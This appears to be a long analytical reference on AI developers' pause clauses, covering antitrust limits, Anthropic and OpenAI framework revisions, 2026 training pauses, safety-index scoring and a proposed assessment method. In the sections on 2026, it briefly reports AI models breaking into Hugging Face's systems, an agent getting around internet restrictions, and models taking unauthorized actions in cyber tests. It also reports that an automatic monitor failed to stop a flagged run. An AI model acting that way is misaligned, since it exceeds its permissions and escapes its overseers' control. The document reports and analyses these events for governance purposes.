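*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a legal obstacle that better verification would not remove. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

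The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. If each decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal agreement is much riskier. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, companies could instead sign separate contracts with a shared auditor. Felstead considers this easier to defend but still open to challenge. The terms that would make a pause believable, such as inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that the companies had made an agreement.

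Safety may not be a defense to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because bidding would lead to dangerous work. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause, since an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in the companies' dealings. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and possible triple damages. State attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

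The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead would like any new guidelines to explain when courts could weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it outright. A law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would solve most of the problem, because developers who stop to obey a law are not conspiring. In June 2026, however, Felstead saw no sign that such a law was imminent.

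Companies could still stop one by one, so a promise to pause if others do is not quite a promise on an impossible condition, which contract law disregards. But a developer that does nothing about these obstacles can repeat the promise every year with very little risk of having to pause. A developer that pays for research on verification or presses Congress for a law makes its own condition more likely to be met, and an insincere developer would have little reason to do that. The Anthropic Institute has said it will help build the verification systems, so outsiders can check whether it does.

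## What became of AI developers' pause and escalation clauses?

Anthropic and OpenAI both published pause clauses in late 2023. Anthropic removed its clause in February 2026 and is not known to have paused under it. OpenAI's clause was still in force that August, when the company found that a new model might meet the clause's condition. Most of the evidence on whether developers keep such clauses, and for how long, comes from these two cases.

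### Anthropic's escalation in May 2025

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind its scaling. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own protections. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first Anthropic model to trigger the ASL-3 protections. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company's evaluators had found that the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons.

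Anthropic wasn't sure that the model had crossed the threshold but switched the protections on as a precaution, so the escalation clause took effect. Because the protections were ready in time, Anthropic released the model with them in place and did not need to use the pause clause.

Whether the policy deserves credit for those protections depends on what Anthropic would have built without it. When the company replaced the policy in 2026, it said the old version had pushed it to develop the filters that block requests for help with weapons. Karnofsky also thought the policy had driven work on safeguards. Both accounts come from insiders, but Karnofsky was arguing for removing the pause clause at the time, and crediting the old policy didn't help his case.

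A comparison with other companies would be better evidence, but the obvious comparison, with OpenAI, doesn't show what a developer without an escalation clause would have done. OpenAI was also strengthening its biological safeguards in mid-2025, but it had an escalation clause in its own framework, which OpenAI says it was following as its models approached the High threshold for biology.

In 2023 Anthropic also made a related promise to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would know what the next level of danger looked like before it built models at the current one. A revision in October 2024 changed how the levels worked and dropped the promise about seven months before it would have come due. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic later added, correctly, that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the original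 promise had also covered detailed tests to give early warning. Anthropic did not flag the removal in the main version history on its website, but discussed it in a marked-up document linked from the same page.

### The case for removing the pause clause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, ended the general promise to pause. It added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, and left the narrower commitments that depend on what competitors do in Appendix A.

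Karnofsky's two main objections to the old clause were that it had little public benefit and that it put pressure on risk assessors. Each concerns a factor in the formula for a pause clause. The first amounts to a claim that a pause would avert only a small share of the harm, and the second to a claim that the clause made detection worse.

He had also argued from the start that companies should expect to revise these policies. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared them to a "minimum viable product", an early release that a company tries out and improves. He contrasted this with mature industries, where risk management rests on extensive research, and thought AI could take decades to reach that point. He thought it more useful for critics to ask how often companies revised their frameworks and whether they resolved the open questions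 they had listed than to complain about a lack of rigor. A policy on its eighth version does well by that standard.

Critics think Anthropic broke its promise. The Next Web more mildly listed a weakened safety pledge among the contradictions in the company's year. The critics have a good argument, because the 2023 text allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, and it was entirely foreseeable then that commercial rivals might not pause. Letting the promise lapse when rivals keep going also changes what was promised.

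The Centre for the Governance of AI's mixed verdict on version 3.0 seems right. The risk reports give outsiders information that the old policy did not guarantee, and a company that doubts it would pause is more honest if it stops promising to. But Karnofsky's comparison with an early product release also counts against Anthropic. People who join a company or soften a law because of a promise to pause would give much less weight to a draft. If the clause was always a draft, Anthropic should have received only as much goodwill for it, from 2023 onward, as a draft deserves.

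If Anthropic's leaders had come to believe that pausing unilaterally was pointless, the probability that the company would honour its pause clause had already fallen before it removed the clause. An assessor who gives the clause full credit until the day of its removal and none afterward will therefore give it too much credit for the months just before.

### OpenAI's summer of 2026

OpenAI first published its pause clause in December 2023, and nothing tested it for about 32 months. Then two separate problems occurred within weeks of each other, and reports often conflated them.

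In July 2026, during an internal test of cyber capabilities, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, both with some of their usual refusals reduced for the test. In early August, OpenAI found signs that Astra, another unreleased model that was not involved in the incident, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

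The table shows what the company did. The company paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks by trial and error and is rewarded for success.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Stopped many runs that used tools, then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | Hugging Face |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability; paused Astra work that fell below a new security standard | Astra's test results |
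| August 18 | Kept its largest planned training run on hold; promised to revise its framework | Both |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| September 1 | Designated Astra as Critical; judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Further tests of Astra |

The two-week pause drew more attention than any other step, but the clause did not cause it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused certain training "for two weeks after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to harden its training systems. Some Astra training also stopped as part of that wider response. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause alongside the framework's commitment to stop at the Critical level, so a reader could easily conclude that the commitment had led to the pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,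 encouraged the same reading when he wrote, in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety.

The steps that trace back to the framework are smaller. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause, but only of "internal activities involving Astra that do not yet meet" the stricter security requirements. The finding also led the company to monitor every use of Astra with tools, although its existing rule covered only training and evaluation. OpenAI delayed Astra's release as well. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown, and a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

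The large training run is an intermediate case. OpenAI delayed the run, which was for future versions of Astra, while it set higher security standards for the training environment. Both the incident and the Astra finding had made that work more urgent. Without either one, the run would probably have started sooner, but nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed to the delay.

OpenAI might have restricted Astra even without a framework. It was already rebuilding the same systems because of the Hugging Face break-in, and having just had to explain that incident, it had plenty of reasons to be careful with a model that was better at hacking. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) dates the extra monitoring to the August 7 finding, which is fairly specific evidence that the threshold changed something. The threshold also led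 to the public announcement, since without a published definition of Critical there would have been no finding to announce.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI never stopped work on Astra altogether. On August 18 some Astra training and evaluation continued under the new security requirements, while "a significant number" of workloads were on hold until they met them. If the clause's phrase "halt further development" meant stopping all work on a Critical model, OpenAI did less than it promised.

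OpenAI's wording is lenient because it only requires the company to specify its safeguards before resuming. A company that writes its standard quickly can restart quickly, whatever state its systems are in. OpenAI's separate requirement to limit risks during development is more constraining, since it applies "irrespective of deployment plans". Stopping only the work that fell short of the new standard is a reasonable way to meet that requirement.

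Whether OpenAI had to halt also depends on when the clause was triggered. OpenAI did not designate Astra as Critical until September 1, four days after it had restarted the large run. If the clause applied only from the designation, OpenAI did not have to halt, because it had its safeguards by then. To its credit, it acted 25 days before the designation, when it could say only that Critical capability was possible. Its announcements also did not invoke the escape clause.

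So OpenAI broke no clear term, and it took burdensome precautions before it had to. It also decided when the trigger had occurred, what standard would end the restrictions, and whether it had met that standard. By September there was strong evidence that Astra was dangerous. It had scored 100 percent on one test of its ability to exploit known software flaws, and it had succeeded against well-defended software in tests led by experts. Outsiders had a harder time judging whether the safeguards were good enough. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving prohibited cyber help, the model refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, and there are other layers of protection besides the model's refusals, but the framework sets no minimum refusal rate.

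OpenAI has treated the Critical finding as a reason to rewrite its safety framework. On August 18, 11 days after the finding, it promised to "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewriting had begun now that models were reaching thresholds mostly written in 2023. OpenAI gave no completion date. It had expected to finish an update before any model became Critical, but a model reached that level first, and the September designation used the old definition.

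The rewrite may well improve the framework, which was not designed for models that break out of their own tests. OpenAI's November 30 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, gives some idea of the company's thinking. It proposes common standards that would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the model. The statement ties the thresholds largely to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and no longer to particular dangers such as cyberattacks. A trigger based on perplexity would be much easier to measure than one based on "hardened" targets, but further removed from the harm.

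### Pausing without a promise

Neither company needed a clause to pause in the second half of 2026. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions that should have kept it off the internet. The company then stopped all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested its systems further (quoted in Business Standard, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also abandoned training the model involved. This pause was much broader than anything OpenAI did about Astra under the framework.

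Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. In its own report, the company gives the September 20 incident as the first reason. OpenAI told reporters that it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged, and in November it said this pause had come at "a real competitive cost".

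Anthropic also paused, five months after removing its promise to do so. After its models took unauthorized actions during cybersecurity tests, it stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the pause covered only the higher-risk environments used for reinforcement learning. Anthropic had said in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. That statement can be consistent with the pause, because Anthropic never stopped all training.

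On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic wanted time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, and that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted the delay. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, he added that the company would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, and that smaller research projects would continue in the meantime. None of these reports ties the delay to a clause in Anthropic's policy.

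| Pause in 2026 | What stopped | Clause cited | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after July incident | Reinforcement learning on latest models, for two weeks | None | Harder research systems, more monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | Astra work below the new security standard | Preparedness Framework | Each workload meets the standard |
| Anthropic, after July incidents | Higher-risk training environments | None | Manual review or better monitoring |
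| OpenAI, September | All training, evaluation and tool use for top models | None | Gap closed, more testing |
| Anthropic, November | Start of training for the next model | None | Company satisfied with its progress |

The pauses are evidence that developers will sometimes stop without a binding promise, so they reduce the credit a clause should get. If a reader concludes from them that a developer would pause in 60 percent of serious cases without a clause and 75 percent with one, the clause gets credit for the difference of 15 percentage points.

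Most of these decisions followed an embarrassing incident, though. An incident attracts attention from legislators, customers and employees, which makes it harder for a developer to carry on as before. A pause clause matters most when tests show danger but nothing has yet gone wrong in public, and the Astra finding is the only entry in the table where a named threshold prompted action in that situation. Anthropic's November delay also came without an incident, but no outsider could have predicted it from a published rule.

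Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A pause clause can provide that predictability because staff and rivals know in advance what will cause a pause. If the pause doesn't happen, outsiders can hold the company to its promise, whereas a developer that has promised nothing can call any slowdown generous.

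A clause doesn't by itself let outsiders verify that a developer followed it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when training starts. The author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic mentioned one of more than a month in the October filing for its stock market listing, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. Such a filing is useful evidence because a company has much more to lose by misleading investors than by exaggerating in a blog post.

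Anthropic's listing also makes it possible to study how investors react to a pause. Its shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning the six-week delay made headlines, but that is weak evidence that investors didn't see the delay as a serious loss. The author notes that funds tracking a major share index had to buy the stock that day, and the filing had already disclosed the delay. An unexpected pause on an ordinary trading day would be a better test.

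Amodei has also promised that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out or why it would then stop. The promise has a trigger of sorts, but no threshold, test or outside judge. The 2023 clause was vague in places, but an employee could at least have checked whether Anthropic had the protections the clause listed.

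Developers can also fail to follow written procedures without intending to. On August 18 OpenAI said that when its monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and must otherwise pause the activity. In the September incident the training run should have stopped automatically but did not, which caused confusion over whether to stop it at all. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If the alert was of the most serious kind, OpenAI missed its own deadline by about two hours within five weeks of publishing it. Nobody seems to have decided to break the rule, so the honour probability has to account for technical failures and confusion as well as bad faith.

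### How much of a framework survives a revision?

Removing a pause clause makes news, but companies change many smaller commitments with little notice. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every available version of 12 developers' safety frameworks and traced each commitment from one version to the next. The study covers 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its trigger, or how strongly it bound the company.

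Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated one. Companies also added 173 commitments. With these included, those 230 make up about 48 percent of all the changes, so the frameworks weren't simply shrinking. But the percentages count every change equally, and a new commitment to publish a report doesn't replace an old one to stop training.

The largest revisions at Anthropic and OpenAI changed nearly everything. The column for commitments without material change follows from the study's other figures.

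| Revision | Old commitments | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | No material change | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 16 | 22 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 9 | 26 |
| OpenAI, Beta to version 2 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 9 | 10 |

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite left only 9 of the 69 commitments in version 2.2 of its policy materially unchanged. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, at most about one in four commitments got through a major revision intact. OpenAI's 2025 revision kept its pause clause in some form, so the average is a poor way to predict what will happen to any particular commitment.

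Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would have learned about each change. Eight of the 12 pairs came with such an account. On a strict standard, which requires the account to convey what changed and in which direction, 64 percent of material changes went unreported. On a lenient standard, which requires only a mention of the general class of commitment, 30 percent did. Companies failed to report weakenings more often than strengthenings (70 percent versus 52 percent on the strict standard).

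Anthropic was open about removing its pause clause. In its account of version 3.0, it explained at length why it had loosened the commitments that bound it regardless of what rivals did. It did not mention less prominent changes, such as dropping a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, the largest.

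A developer can also weaken a commitment while keeping its name. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to include, as an example, doubling the 2020–2024 pace of progress. The next version compares progress only with "historical rates", although the announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened".

The study has important limits. Claude models did the first round of coding, and all the later checks also relied on AI models, so no second person has coded the changes independently. It is awkward that Anthropic's models helped assess Anthropic's policy, although the study reflects badly enough on Anthropic that favoritism is hard to see. The coders agreed well on whether a change was material but less on whether a company had fully or only partly announced it, so the strict figure is less reliable than the lenient one. The study also doesn't compare other industries,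 so 64 percent may be normal for documents of this kind. Zhu makes no claim about intent, and the people who write a summary of changes may just be more interested in what they have added.

### Estimating survival and honour

The earlier example assumed that a pause clause had a 25 percent chance of withdrawal each year. The record now allows a rough check. Anthropic's clause lasted 29 months before its removal, and OpenAI's lasted 32 months before its condition arose, which makes one removal in about five years combined. That gives a rate of about 20 percent a year, close to the assumed figure, but an estimate based on one removal is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the yearly chance is about 0.5 to 67 percent.

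The timing of the changes is more informative than their number. Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 several months before the definition was due, and removed the pause clause at a time when, by Karnofsky's account, declaring that a higher threshold had been crossed could have been very damaging. OpenAI began rewriting its framework within two weeks of the Critical finding. This fits the earlier suspicion that developers tend to withdraw commitments near a threshold. OpenAI's clause is the counterexample, because it was still in force on the day it was needed.

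Astra is the only case so far in which the condition in a leading developer's published pause clause was met, or came close enough to being met for the company to act. It should slightly raise a reader's estimate of OpenAI's honour probability. Suppose the reader had thought OpenAI equally likely to be a reliable developer, which keeps such promises 80 percent of the time, or an unreliable one, which keeps them 20 percent of the time. The reader would then have put the chance of OpenAI keeping its next promise at 50 percent. Passing a clean test would have raised that to 68 percent.

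August was an imperfect test because the restrictions were partial, the company had suitable safeguards within weeks, and it was already strengthening its security for another reason. To take invented numbers, if an unreliable developer would have done the same 60 percent of the time under those conditions, the estimate for the next hard case rises only from 50 to 54 percent. An easy success should therefore change opinion very little. A case in which adequate safeguards were a year away and a rival was about to overtake the company would provide much stronger evidence.

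Anthropic's record is mixed. It kept an escalation clause when the protections were ready and their cost was reasonable, which is good evidence that it would keep similar promises under similar conditions. But it dropped its 2023 pause clause before anything clearly triggered it, so no one saw whether the company would honour it. The later pauses make it more plausible that Anthropic would stop in an emergency, but they don't make up for the loss of the clause, which was meant to settle the decision before the company knew what it would lose by stopping.

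OpenAI has not announced a Critical model in the other two areas covered by its framework, which are biological and chemical weapons, and AI research. If its rewrite of the framework keeps the pause clauses for both areas at least as strict, now that the company has seen how burdensome the cybersecurity clause can be, there will be more reason than there was in August to expect such clauses to last.

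## How should an assessor score an untriggered commitment?

Outside groups already grade AI developers on their safety commitments, and journalists, regulators and job applicants read the results. A pause clause that has never been triggered is hard to fit into an overall score, as two of the most detailed sets of grades show.

### What current scores measure

The nonprofit SaferAI grades what developers have written down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), scores 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent.

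One criterion is whether the developer has a policy of pausing development until it can meet its own safety requirements. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each scored 50 percent. Five others scored 25 percent, two scored 10 percent and Cohere scored zero.

The four companies that scored 50 percent made different promises. OpenAI said it would "halt further development" at its Critical level. Meta said it would stop too, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so a model that only matched a dangerous rival might not count. xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system." SaferAI marks companies down for wording that leaves them a choice, but its scale has no step between 25 and 50 percent, and xAI received the same score as OpenAI.

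The pause criterion makes up 3.25 percent of the total score. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still had the pause clause. If Anthropic had deleted the clause and changed nothing else, it would have lost about 1.6 of its 34 points. That would probably have put it just behind OpenAI, which scored 33. Still, 1.6 points is a small penalty for removing the policy's best-known promise.

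A bigger problem is that SaferAI averages its scores, so a strong answer on one criterion can make up for a weak one on another, whereas the factors in the formula for a pause clause multiply. xAI scored zero both on showing that its tests would match the efforts of a real attacker and on saying how often it would test. If a company may not notice a dangerous model, its promise to stop for one provides little protection, whatever it scores on pausing. SaferAI's method suits its main purpose of showing each company where its framework falls short, but assessors shouldn't read the total as an estimate of how much protection the framework provides.

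Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they score documents, and that a company may do more or less than it promises in them. For example, xAI had committed to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual safety report. Its draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and xAI left the thresholds out of the final framework, which it published the next month. Anyone who read only the final version would have found no sign that a model had exceeded a threshold.

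The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also covers conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to June 3. No company got an overall grade above C+. Under Risk Assessment, the experts graded the tests that companies had run. Under Current Harms, they looked mainly at results, such as models' performance on safety benchmarks. Only the Safety Frameworks area is mostly about written policies.

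A company's ranking depends on what the assessor measures. SaferAI put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Index gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+.

The Index's reviewers did consider pause clauses. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." Yet Anthropic got the best grade for its framework, a B−. That may be fair, since the rest of its policy is unusually detailed. But the reviewers chose their own weights and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can tell how much the retreat lowered Anthropic's grade. The reviewers also grouped Anthropic, which had removed its general promise to pause, with OpenAI, whose promise was still in force.

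Some readers will also discount the grades because of who gave them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned about catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalizes companies that release their models openly.

Both sets of grades also go out of date quickly. The Index's grading sheets cite version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from April 29, 2026. Version 3.3, published on May 26, changed the trigger threshold for models that could help produce new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, the month the Index came out.

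### What the law credits

California's *SB 53* (2025) lets the state fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law requires each large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require a promise to pause. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

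Developer A, which has a pause clause, therefore risks a fine that developer B does not. This makes A's promise a little more believable. A pause could cost a leading developer far more than $1 million, so the fine alone would rarely change the decision whether to pause, but a public lawsuit might. The law also gives A a reason to keep its wording vague, because a precise promise is easier to break.

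California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification," it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define that phrase, and the justification need not list every change, which matters because Zhu found that developers' own accounts leave out most of them.

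The 30 days start when the change is made, so the public may get no warning. A developer could rewrite its pause clause on the day a model crossed the threshold and explain the change almost a month later. A court might hold the developer to the old version in the meantime, but this is untested.

Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must keep a safety framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Measure 4.1, they must also set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, explain how these guide their decisions, and leave a safety margin in case their protections fail. A company can meet or miss these requirements in a year when no model comes near a threshold. Many would have needed to improve in late 2025, when all 12 developers in SaferAI's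 study scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, though SaferAI did not check whether they complied with the code.

### Breaking a promise that never came due

A developer can't have broken its promise to pause if nothing triggered a pause. But most pause clauses depend on other promises that always apply, and the developer can break those even without a trigger.

Testing is the most important commitment to check. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set how often the company would test its models, measured in both months and growth in the computing power used to train them. A developer that skipped a scheduled round of testing would break its framework even if a later test showed that the model was harmless. The same goes for promises to publish results, protect models from theft, or let staff report violations anonymously.

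SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework. If a company's managers had privately decided never to pause, but the company kept telling the public that it was ready to, it might be violating this prohibition even if it never reached the threshold. Proving this would probably take a whistleblower or internal documents.

It is harder to say whether a developer breaks its framework by deliberately running weak tests, because it has kept to the schedule and experts may disagree about whether the tests were good enough. An assessor doesn't need to decide whether this is a breach, but should lower the estimate of how likely the developer is to detect a dangerous model. The assessor should do the same for gaps in testing. For instance, the Index reports that some of OpenAI's outside testing finished only after the company had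 been using a model widely internally for a while.

### Why hindsight misleads assessors

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked students to judge other people's decisions. In one case, a doctor chose to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, knowing that 8 percent of patients die from the operation. Students rated the decision higher when the man lived than when he died, though the doctor had known the same odds either way. Yet when asked, students said that the outcome shouldn't affect their ratings. In cases about gambling, they also rated a choice higher when the option the person had turned down went badly.

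An assessor can make the same mistake with a pause clause. The clause looks like a public relations exercise after three uneventful years and looks wise after a disaster at a rival company, even though its text and the reasons for adopting it have not changed.

Outcomes are sometimes relevant. The students knew everything the doctor had known, so they learned nothing new about the decision from the man's death. Outsiders know much less about an AI developer, so a year in which the commitment isn't triggered gives them some evidence that dangerous models were further off than people thought. An assessor can use that evidence to lower next year's estimate of the danger, but not to lower the score for last year's precautions.

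Voters seem to make a related mistake. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US presidential election results with government spending on disasters. The president's party gained votes where the government had paid for relief after a disaster, but not where it had paid to prepare for one. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevents about $15 of later damage, so voters were failing to reward the better use of their money. An AI safety index that gave points for pausing but none for having safeguards ready would likewise give developers too little incentive to prepare.

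People also drop protection they haven't used. *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program* (Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther, 2012) covers policies in force between 2001 and 2009. The typical household kept its policy for only two to four years, although Americans stay in a home for about seven years on average. The records can't show why people stopped paying. Some may have moved or run short of money, but a few dry years may also have made the premiums look wasted. If an assessor took points off a pause clause for each year it wasn't triggered, developers would have a similar reason to drop it.

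### A proposed procedure

The procedure below is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tried it on real developers.

Before the year begins, the assessor should publish a list of the dangers that the clause covers, an estimate of how likely each one is, and a description of what evidence would change the score. Several forecasters working separately could make the estimates. The estimates will be rough, but publishing them early stops the assessor from deciding at the end of the year that the danger was never real, or that it was obvious all along.

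An assessor should score standby value, the incentive effect and information separately because they rest on different evidence. Standby value depends mostly on the wording of the clause and the company's interests. The incentive effect depends mostly on what the company did and what it would otherwise have done, and information depends mostly on what readers can safely conclude from the promise. If an assessor publishes only a total, a company with good safeguards and an empty promise may look the same as one with weak safeguards and a binding promise.

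The separate scores can still overlap. If the clause leads a company to build safeguards, the company will need to pause in fewer situations, so the standby value falls. Assessors can also easily count information twice, by mistaking greater confidence in the developer's sincerity for extra protection. Information should earn points only if it leads to a better decision, such as inspecting the right companies.

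Then the assessor should subtract the harm from false reassurance, which happens when people take less care because they think a promise protects them more than it does. Outside testers may look elsewhere, or a customer may skip its own checks. Legislators may also put off a law because the industry seems to have the problem under control. Delaying a law can do much more harm than the other two, because the law would have covered every developer, including those that promised nothing.

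Voluntary commitments could also encourage legislation, since lawmakers in California and Europe built on frameworks that companies had already adopted. An assessor should therefore look for evidence about the particular company, such as whether it cites its pause clause when it lobbies against a bill.

Finally, the assessor should rescore the clause whenever the developer revises it or a model comes close to the threshold, as Astra did in August 2026.

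### Scoring A and B

An assessor can apply this to developers A and B by imagining the coming year playing out 1,000 times. In 100 of those years, each company trains a model that crosses A's threshold. The public is safe if the company has safeguards ready or pauses, and exposed to danger otherwise. B is identical to A except that it has no pause clause, so it shows what A would have done without one. All the numbers are invented.

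| In the 100 dangerous years | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Has safeguards ready | 60 | 50 |
| Has no safeguards but detects the danger | 32 | 40 |
| Detects the danger and pauses | 16 | 10 |
| Public is safe | 76 | 60 |

Without safeguards, both companies detect the danger 80 percent of the time. A then pauses half the time and B a quarter of the time.

The clause keeps the public safe in 16 more years. Eight of those years come from the incentive effect. A has safeguards ready in 10 more years than B, but it would have paused anyway in two of those. The other eight come from standby value. In the 32 years when A detects a danger it isn't ready for, the clause raises the chance of a pause by 25 percentage points.

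An assessor who calculated the two effects separately might get 20 instead of 16. The extra safeguards would count for 10. The pauses would also count for 10 if the assessor applied the 25 points to all 40 years in which A would have detected a danger without the extra safeguards. That total is four too high because it counts the public as protected twice in the same year.

A's clause is easy to copy, so it gets no credit for information. As in the earlier example of a regulator choosing which companies to inspect, a clause that is easy to copy isn't informative enough to justify skipping any inspections.

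The clause can also cause harm. Suppose outside testers trust A's clause and look less closely at its models, which adds four years of public exposure. Suppose also that legislators drop a bill because of A's promise. The bill had a 10 percent chance of becoming law this year, and the law would have protected the public in half of the years when nothing else did. Without the clause, each company would have left the public exposed for a total of 40 years. Losing the chance of the law therefore adds an expected two years of exposure at each company (10 percent of half of 40).

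| Part of A's score | Years in which the public is safe |
|---|---|
| Incentive effect | +8 |
| Standby value | +8 |
| Information | 0 |
| False reassurance | −4 |
| Delayed law, effect at A | −2 |
| Delayed law, effect at B | −2 |
| Total | 8 |

The clause is still worth having, but its value is half what it first seemed. With five developers like B, losing the law would subtract 12 years and bring the total to zero. The public would then be no better off, even though A's own models would still be safer.

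The total is also very uncertain. It would be 1.6 if the clause raised the chance of a pause by 5 percentage points, and 12.8 if the clause raised it by 40. The assessor should publish that range along with the estimate of 8. The example leaves out what A spends on testing and what the public loses when a false alarm delays a useful model, either of which would lower the score.

B gets zero for its commitment because it made none, but that score doesn't measure how safe B is. If B had safeguards ready in 80 of the 100 dangerous years, the public would be safe from its models in 84 of them, compared with 72 for A after allowing for the careless testers. B would then be the safer company, but a ranking based on promises would put A first.

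If the year ends and nothing has triggered the clause, A keeps its 8 points, as it would under the accountants' approach.

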